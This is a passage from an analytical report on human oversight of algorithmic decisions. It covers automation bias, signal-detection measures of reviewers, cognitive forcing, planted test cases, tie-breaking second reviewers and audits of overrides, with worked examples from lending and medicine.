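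The second step matters more, and it depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. Suppose caseworkers deciding alone get 12 benefit claims in 100 wrong. An algorithm gets 20 wrong, and reviewers catch 5 of those errors, leaving 15. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewers prevent 5 errors. If it adopted the algorithm only because a human would check it, the rule has done harm, because claimants face 3 more errors per 100 claims than before, even with the reviewers' corrections.

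Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Others think oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose framework the EDPS adopts, treat it as one way of reducing risk and set out four conditions for it to be effective. The best evidence for this view is the child-protection staff in Allegheny County, who caught many wrong scores. Green's first step is too strong if it means that people can never oversee algorithms effectively, but many employers won't give reviewers the access to records and the experience that the Allegheny staff had.

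The EDPS recommends training, enough time and protection for staff who override a system, but agrees with Green that relying on reviewers alone can legitimise defective systems. It also wants public evaluation before deployment and would prohibit any system that violates fundamental rights. It seems right to evaluate a system, and prohibit it if necessary, before relying on reviewers. Reviewers can't repair a model that is wrong about a whole class of people, and their presence shouldn't be the reason an agency feels able to use one.

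There is less evidence for Green's claim about legitimacy than for his claim about human limits. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. According to the EDPS, the provider relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time or knowledge to do so. This fits Green's account, but the EDPS's source is a blog post. A proper test of the legitimacy claim would examine whether agencies adopt worse algorithms when a human will review the output, and none of the experiments in this report did that.

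### How would anyone check?

The disagreement would matter less if regulators could tell good oversight from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to assess it. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has been trained, and has a stop button. Or the auditor can run an experiment to see whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

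Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one even if its reviewers catch no errors. The doctors in the Pakistani trial who were trained in AI would probably have satisfied a reasonable checklist, yet faulty advice still misled them. Asking reviewers whether they are aware of their bias is no better, since people in several experiments misjudged how much a machine had influenced them.

Experiments measure the right thing, which is how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but they need a lot of data. Suppose a loan model's recommendation is wrong in 5% of cases. An auditor who watches an officer handle 200 files will see about 10 wrong recommendations. If the officer overrides 6 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 83%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would take more than 90 wrong recommendations, or over 1,800 files. The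 auditor could plant extra errors to save time, but reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare, so a test full of errors would probably overstate the share they normally catch.

In lending, the selective labels problem also leaves many of the right answers unknown. Langer and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with fairness, since no system can satisfy all of its definitions at once. They also warn that oversight in one setting may reveal little about oversight in another, and that it is unclear how often organisations should repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Their short position paper has no data of its own, but the Digital Omnibus has since borne out its concern about missing standards.

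Langer and colleagues note that without standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. Small companies, with no compliance department to tell them what is enough, may instead avoid AI altogether.

They suggest combining the two methods, using an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. Records of what reviewers do could help decide where to look. The ICO suspected managers of rubber-stamping without running an experiment, because there was evidence that they were unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers. A lender could similarly record whether an officer opened the file before accepting a refusal. If she didn't, the review was a formality, but if she did, the record can't show whether she was thinking about the applicant or about what her supervisor would see in the log.

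## Designing oversight around these limits

An access log shows whether a loan officer opened a file, but not whether she was in any position to catch a mistake in it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four things she would need:

- causal power, meaning that she can really change the outcome (a stop button that doesn't work, or an office that ignores objections, doesn't count);
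- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it;
- self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and follow it through, which a very dull job can prevent by making her attention drift;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and not, say, to keep certain applicants out.

On their account, the first three make a person morally responsible for the result, and adding the fourth makes her an effective overseer. An officer who gets two minutes per file and can't open the original records lacks the knowledge she needs. She will miss errors, but she isn't morally responsible for missing them, so a lender can't fairly keep her there to take the blame.

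Article 14 of the AI Act deals mostly with an overseer's power and knowledge, but fear of blame, prejudice and loyalty to an employer affect her intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who must file a report after every override and may leave the output alone if she thinks she has no good explanation.

### Spotting errors and being willing to object

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error once they have some evidence of one.

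Both come from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of right ones that she overrides. The function Z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 16% becomes −1. Then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Suppose the loan officer reviews 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The last column counts the errors she misses plus the good recommendations she rejects:

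| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer today | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 39 |
| After her employer rewards objections | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 62 |
| After training that helps her see errors | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 | 18 |

The reward moved the reviewer's criterion and the training raised her sensitivity, but an auditor who counted only the errors she caught would think both worked equally well. If she accepted every recommendation, she would make 20 wrong decisions. With a sensitivity of 1, even the best criterion would leave her with between 19 and 20, so no warning or bonus could make her review much better than accepting everything.

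Fear of blame also affects the criterion. A judge may see that a recommendation is wrong and still want overwhelming evidence before she departs from it. Prejudice can lead a reviewer to apply a different criterion to each group. Langer and colleagues also want people to look for unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which overrides are hits.

Training doesn't always help people detect an automated aid's errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow the aid's wrong directions, but it didn't help them notice problems the aid had failed to report.

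Displays can also work mostly by changing how willing people are to agree with the AI, whether its advice is right or wrong. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people with the fullest display followed more right advice than people with the plainest one, but they also followed more wrong advice. The increase for wrong advice was 0.88 times the increase for right advice, where a ratio of 1 would mean that only their willingness to agree had changed. Their accuracy still rose because the AI was right three times out of four.

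### Judging before seeing the output

Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make people think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs on 199 Mechanical Turk workers in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and reasons at once. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The shares who removed the right ingredient were:

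| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, although people without any AI still did much better on those meals. The total number of right answers barely changed because people also passed up good advice. The averages imply that they were right on about 67% of the meals that the AI got right, down from 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off in its summary of the experiment.

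People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 64% of the time when they saw them immediately and 48% with forcing. These figures imply a sensitivity of roughly 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it. Forcing therefore seems to have helped people judge the advice a little, as well as making them more willing to reject it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and people found them more complex to use than the plain display.

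Asking experts to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's had mixed results in one study. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image, while eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, those who judged first agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. On the findings where the right answer was most certain, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

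In the second step, radiologists who had already given a diagnosis revised only 70 of 10,560 findings. Those 70 were about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%), so they probably revised too seldom. Judging first did not take longer, since both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* found a clearer benefit. Physicians diagnosed best when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis, and worst without any advice. Those who diagnosed first were better at telling right advice from wrong. Physicians in every group thought aloud as they worked, which may have made them engage with the AI's reasons more than a busy radiologist would.

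People can also become defensive about their first judgement. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Judging first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse in hard ones. The researchers attribute the worse performance to a threat to the doctors' professional identity, especially among senior doctors whose standing depends on deciding for themselves. Doctors find it harder to accept a recommendation that contradicts a diagnosis they have just recorded than one they saw at the start.

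*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The designs were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

The cheapest way for a lender to have loan officers predict first is to add a box where the officer enters her own estimate, such as 30%, before the software shows its estimate of 50%. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, predicting first improved accuracy and shrank the racial gap in how much weight people gave the score. The box would also record the initial estimate the lender needs to calculate the weight of advice.

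### What jurors make of a second reading

A recorded first judgement may also protect the reviewer if something goes wrong. The 2026 follow-up to the mock-jury study, which had 282 participants, gives some support for this. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a 50-year-old who arrives with signs of a stroke and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors then give a blood thinner to the patient, who suffers irreversible brain damage.

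In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then with its result, and reached the same wrong conclusion. The share of participants who blamed him fell from about 75% in the first version to 53% in the second. The rough 95% interval for that drop is 11 to 33 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), in the health care management journal AJMC, notes that the lower figure is close to the share who blamed the radiologist when no AI was involved.

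Unlike the first radiologist, the second looked at the scan twice and formed a view before seeing the AI's, so the study can't show which difference impressed the jurors. It also can't show whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that current incentives push radiologists to agree with the AI, which causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. A double reading could weaken that pressure, though Michael Bernstein, who led the study, acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that it takes more time. But if radiologists revise their first readings as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did, the second look could protect them in court while doing little for patients.

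### Leaving out the recommendation

The software could show the loan officer the 50% without the word "refuse". She would then have to apply her own threshold, and she would have less reason to fear an inquiry into why she overrode a recommendation.

In the experiment reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read about mental health emergencies and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some received advice from a model that was biased towards police help for African American or Muslim people. According to MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, prescriptive advice recommended which kind of help to call, while descriptive advice only flagged a risk of violence.

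People who received no advice showed no bias. According to *Just Following AI Orders*, an earlier workshop paper on the experiment, prescriptive advice from the biased model made both clinicians and non-experts choose the police more often for African American and Muslim people. Participants who saw flags instead kept their original, unbiased decisions. The flags conveyed the same biased information, so the wording mattered. But advice that sways people less when it is wrong will probably also sway them less when it is right. Someone had also chosen the level of risk at which the flag appeared, so it wasn't a pure prediction.

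Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how AI help affected people's criterion. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The criterion here was how much evidence people wanted before saying the theme was present, not before deciding the AI had made a mistake. One group had no help, and three saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without extra material. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

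Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations lowered their criterion, by 0.19 to 0.34. The group that explored the evidence lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from having no help. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because average accuracy doesn't reveal it. It is less clear whether the shift was harmful. Participants started out very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point of 0.

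People who explored the evidence without a recommendation also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9 for those who saw a plain recommendation. In lending, removing the recommendation would mean that loan officers with different thresholds treat the same applicant differently. Where a recommendation is lenient, as in Kentucky, removing it may make people less willing to be lenient, because they could no longer use it to defend their decisions.

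### Answering for the process

A supervisor who judges a loan officer only by how many of her loans default gives her a reason to refuse risky applicants, whatever her software shows. The supervisor could instead ask how she reached her decisions.

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself. They found that accountability led to harder and more self-critical thinking only when people learned about it before forming an opinion, didn't know what their audience wanted to hear, and expected the audience to be well informed and to care about both accuracy and how they had decided. People who knew their audience's views tended to drift towards them. Those who had already committed to a judgment tended to look for ways to defend it, which is one reason why asking people to judge before they see an algorithm's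 recommendation can backfire.

A supervisor could get close to these conditions by picking ten of an officer's files at random each month and asking her to explain each decision before anyone knows whether the borrowers will repay. He would have to include files in which she agreed with the software, because if she had to defend only her overrides, she could avoid explaining herself by agreeing. At fifteen minutes per file, this would take two and a half hours a month for each officer.

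Research on automated systems supports holding people accountable, but it gives weaker support for holding them accountable for their decision process. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than those who weren't accountable. But performance and accuracy are results, so the experiment doesn't show that accountability for the process works better. The participants also didn't have to worry about public anger.

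Asking people to explain their decisions favours reasons that sound respectable. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the less accurate bail judges were more inclined to detain defendants who had no telephone number. A judge could easily defend that reason to a supervisor, though it did not predict misconduct well. A loan officer who senses a real problem in a file but can't put it into words would find it harder to defend a good decision. Supervisors therefore need to know which reasons actually predict repayment.

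### Planted cases

When a system is usually right, its reviewers see few errors, and people find it hard to keep looking for things they seldom see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The same team later found that when targets are rare, the main effect is that people want more evidence before they say one is there. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped reverse this shift.

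In a related method used at airports, software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn at once whether they caught them. A lender could slip a few files with deliberately wrong scores into an officer's queue and tell her afterwards how she did. This would give her feedback she otherwise rarely gets and let the lender measure hits and false alarms directly.

Estimating her hit rate reasonably well would require about 90 wrong recommendations, which would take over four months to collect at one planted file per working day. Her employer would also have to stop every planted file before a letter went out, and tell staff in advance that such files exist. If the results decided who kept their jobs, officers would start overriding anything that looked slightly odd, which is the move from the first row of the signal detection table to the second.

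Planted cases only test for errors that somebody has thought of. The Allegheny fault, which recorded inputs as zero, would have been easy to imitate afterwards, but nobody had planned for it. Planted cases could work well against selective adherence, though. A lender could send two officers the same file with the same score, changing only the applicant's name or neighbourhood. If, over many pairs, officers overrode the score more often for one version than the other, the difference would be hard to explain by anything except the change.

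### A second reviewer

Two people can catch more mistakes than one only if they don't make the same ones. In the flight simulation study that tested training, Skitka and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong directions from the aid and to miss problems it hadn't reported. Both crew members were relying on the same aid, so a partner's agreement added little.

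Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an arrangement that keeps the judgements apart. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If everyone's errors are independent, and each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, the arrangement is right with probability

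pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where one of them is wrong and the tie-breaker is right. With p at 70% and q at 77%, the combined accuracy is 81%, better than the person or the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues applied the arrangement to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects that included skin cancer, fake videos and the chance of re-arrest. It was more accurate than people who simply received AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain came from the way it settled disagreements. The table shows how often the final answer was right when a person and the AI disagreed:

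| | Person sees the AI's advice and decides | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who disagreed with the AI mostly stuck to their own answer, which makes sense only if the AI is usually wrong in those cases, and it wasn't. By these averages, the tie-breaker gained about 7.8 points across all cases when the AI was right and lost about 4.3 when it was wrong. The 47% also shows that errors weren't independent, since the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If a loan officer and a model both misread a thin credit history, they would agree, and nobody would check the case again.

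Keeping the judgements separate removes much of the social pressure, because the first person never has to contradict a machine on the record. It requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Some of this extra work may be worthwhile for weaker reviewers, who gained 8 points over AI advice, compared with 1.9 for the strongest third. But on tasks where people did barely better than chance, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, people who received AI advice with an explanation sometimes did better than those whose judgements were kept separate.

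The researchers did not test the tie-breaking procedure in a workplace. They paired up the answers of participants who had judged the same cases unaided, so the tie-breakers didn't know that anyone had disagreed. A senior colleague who receives a file marked "disputed", with a junior's name and the model's score on it, has much more to react to than the case itself. An office would have to hide the junior's and the model's answers from her to get the same result.

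### Counting overrides by group

A reviewer cannot detect selective adherence from a single file, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three layers of oversight. One person checks outputs as they appear, developers or managers watch how the whole system behaves over weeks, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. The paper assigns the monitoring of fairness between groups to the slower layers, which use aggregate data.

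The number of cases an audit needs depends on the size of the gap between groups. If officers accept 90% of "refuse" recommendations for group A and 70% for group B, a lender would need about 60 such recommendations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 90% and 85%, it would need nearly 700 per group. A whole lender might collect that many in a year, but one officer probably wouldn't. An audit can therefore show that a lender treats groups differently long before it can identify who is responsible, and publishing a ranking of individual officers would mostly assign blame by chance.

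Even a clear gap doesn't prove prejudice, and the lender would still have to check the overrides against later defaults.

### Reviewing fewer cases over time

An organisation could also start by checking every case and check fewer if the system proves reliable. Suppose a health service runs a pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

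The limited list makes delayed review more defensible here than it would be elsewhere. A cream that doesn't suit a patient usually does little lasting harm, so a review a few days later can still correct the choice. If bail decisions were reviewed a few days later, people would already have spent those days in jail.

The first stage reveals only the errors that the physician catches. If 3% of the prescriptions are wrong, a physician who catches every error has a 95% chance of finding at least one among 100 patients. If the physician catches only half the errors, the chance drops to 78%. The physician sees the AI's choice before approving it, and may be less alert by the ninetieth patient than at the first. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones that misled them. A run of approvals could mean that the AI is prescribing well or that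 the physician has stopped checking.

Staged review should catch common and obvious errors, and the weekly samples may show whether the system is getting worse. Staged review is poorly suited to finding differences between groups, however. If one patient in ten has dark skin, the first 500 patients include about 50 with dark skin, and a 4% error rate among them would produce about two errors. The first stage may also miss patients whom the AI wrongly turned away, since they would have no prescription for a physician to approve.

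Having physicians review an AI's prescriptions does little to relieve the pressure on those physicians. In a prominent pilot, a physician may worry about looking obstructive after rejecting many prescriptions, or about a lawsuit after approving a harmful one. Passing moods are probably a smaller concern. Two small changes would help. Physicians could write their own prescription before seeing the AI's for some of the first 100 patients, and the pilot could include a few planted errors.

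### Better reviewers, better institutions or no individual check

Improving reviewers makes most sense where they have information that the software lacks, such as the caller's latest report to a child-protection hotline. Better access to records, more time and practice with feedback can raise their sensitivity, which reduces both missed errors and needless overrides. But knowledge alone may not be enough. Benk and Miller's more knowledgeable participants were better at spotting themes, yet recommendations shifted their criterion as much as other participants'. In the Pakistani trial, faulty chatbot advice still misled doctors who had received twenty hours of training.

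Changing the institution can address influences that training can't. A loan officer may know all about automation bias and still agree with the score because her supervisor counts only the defaults that follow an override. Random reviews, separate judgements and protection for reasonable overrides would make it less risky for her to object. Better job design would also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer role, more insight into where the AI was weak, and contact with other reviewers.

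These workshops show what experts wanted, but not whether it would help them catch more errors. Institutional reform also depends on the people who set the bad incentives. A lender that makes money from fast refusals has little reason to pay for random reviews unless a regulator requires them. An audit that finds a problem after six months helps the applicants already refused only if the lender reopens their cases.

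Removing human review of individual cases may sometimes be the best choice. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a study in which clinicians judged possible skin cancers with and without AI. The clinicians did about 8 points better with AI than without it, but about 2 points worse than the AI alone, or 3 points worse when the AI came with explanations. The 2-point gap is borderline, but the study gives no sign that the clinicians' review added accuracy. Many hospitals would have seen only the 8-point gain, which would usually count as a success.

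The answer can differ for other work. In a coding benchmark cited in the same paper, the AI alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. An employer therefore needs to test the AI alone as well as its reviewers, and repeat the tests as both change.

People can still decide some cases if the check is removed. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, requiring people to choose from the set made the combined decisions more accurate. With such a system, no person would look at some borrowers' files, and the law may forbid that or require a way to contest the result.

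The lender's choice depends on what the loan officer finds out. If she bases her overrides only on the credit history that the model already uses, her review probably adds delay and her own leanings. If she bases them on phone calls with applicants, the lender could let the model decide the clear cases and give her time to speak to every applicant the model would refuse. She could then ask about the missed payments and the new job before she sees the score.
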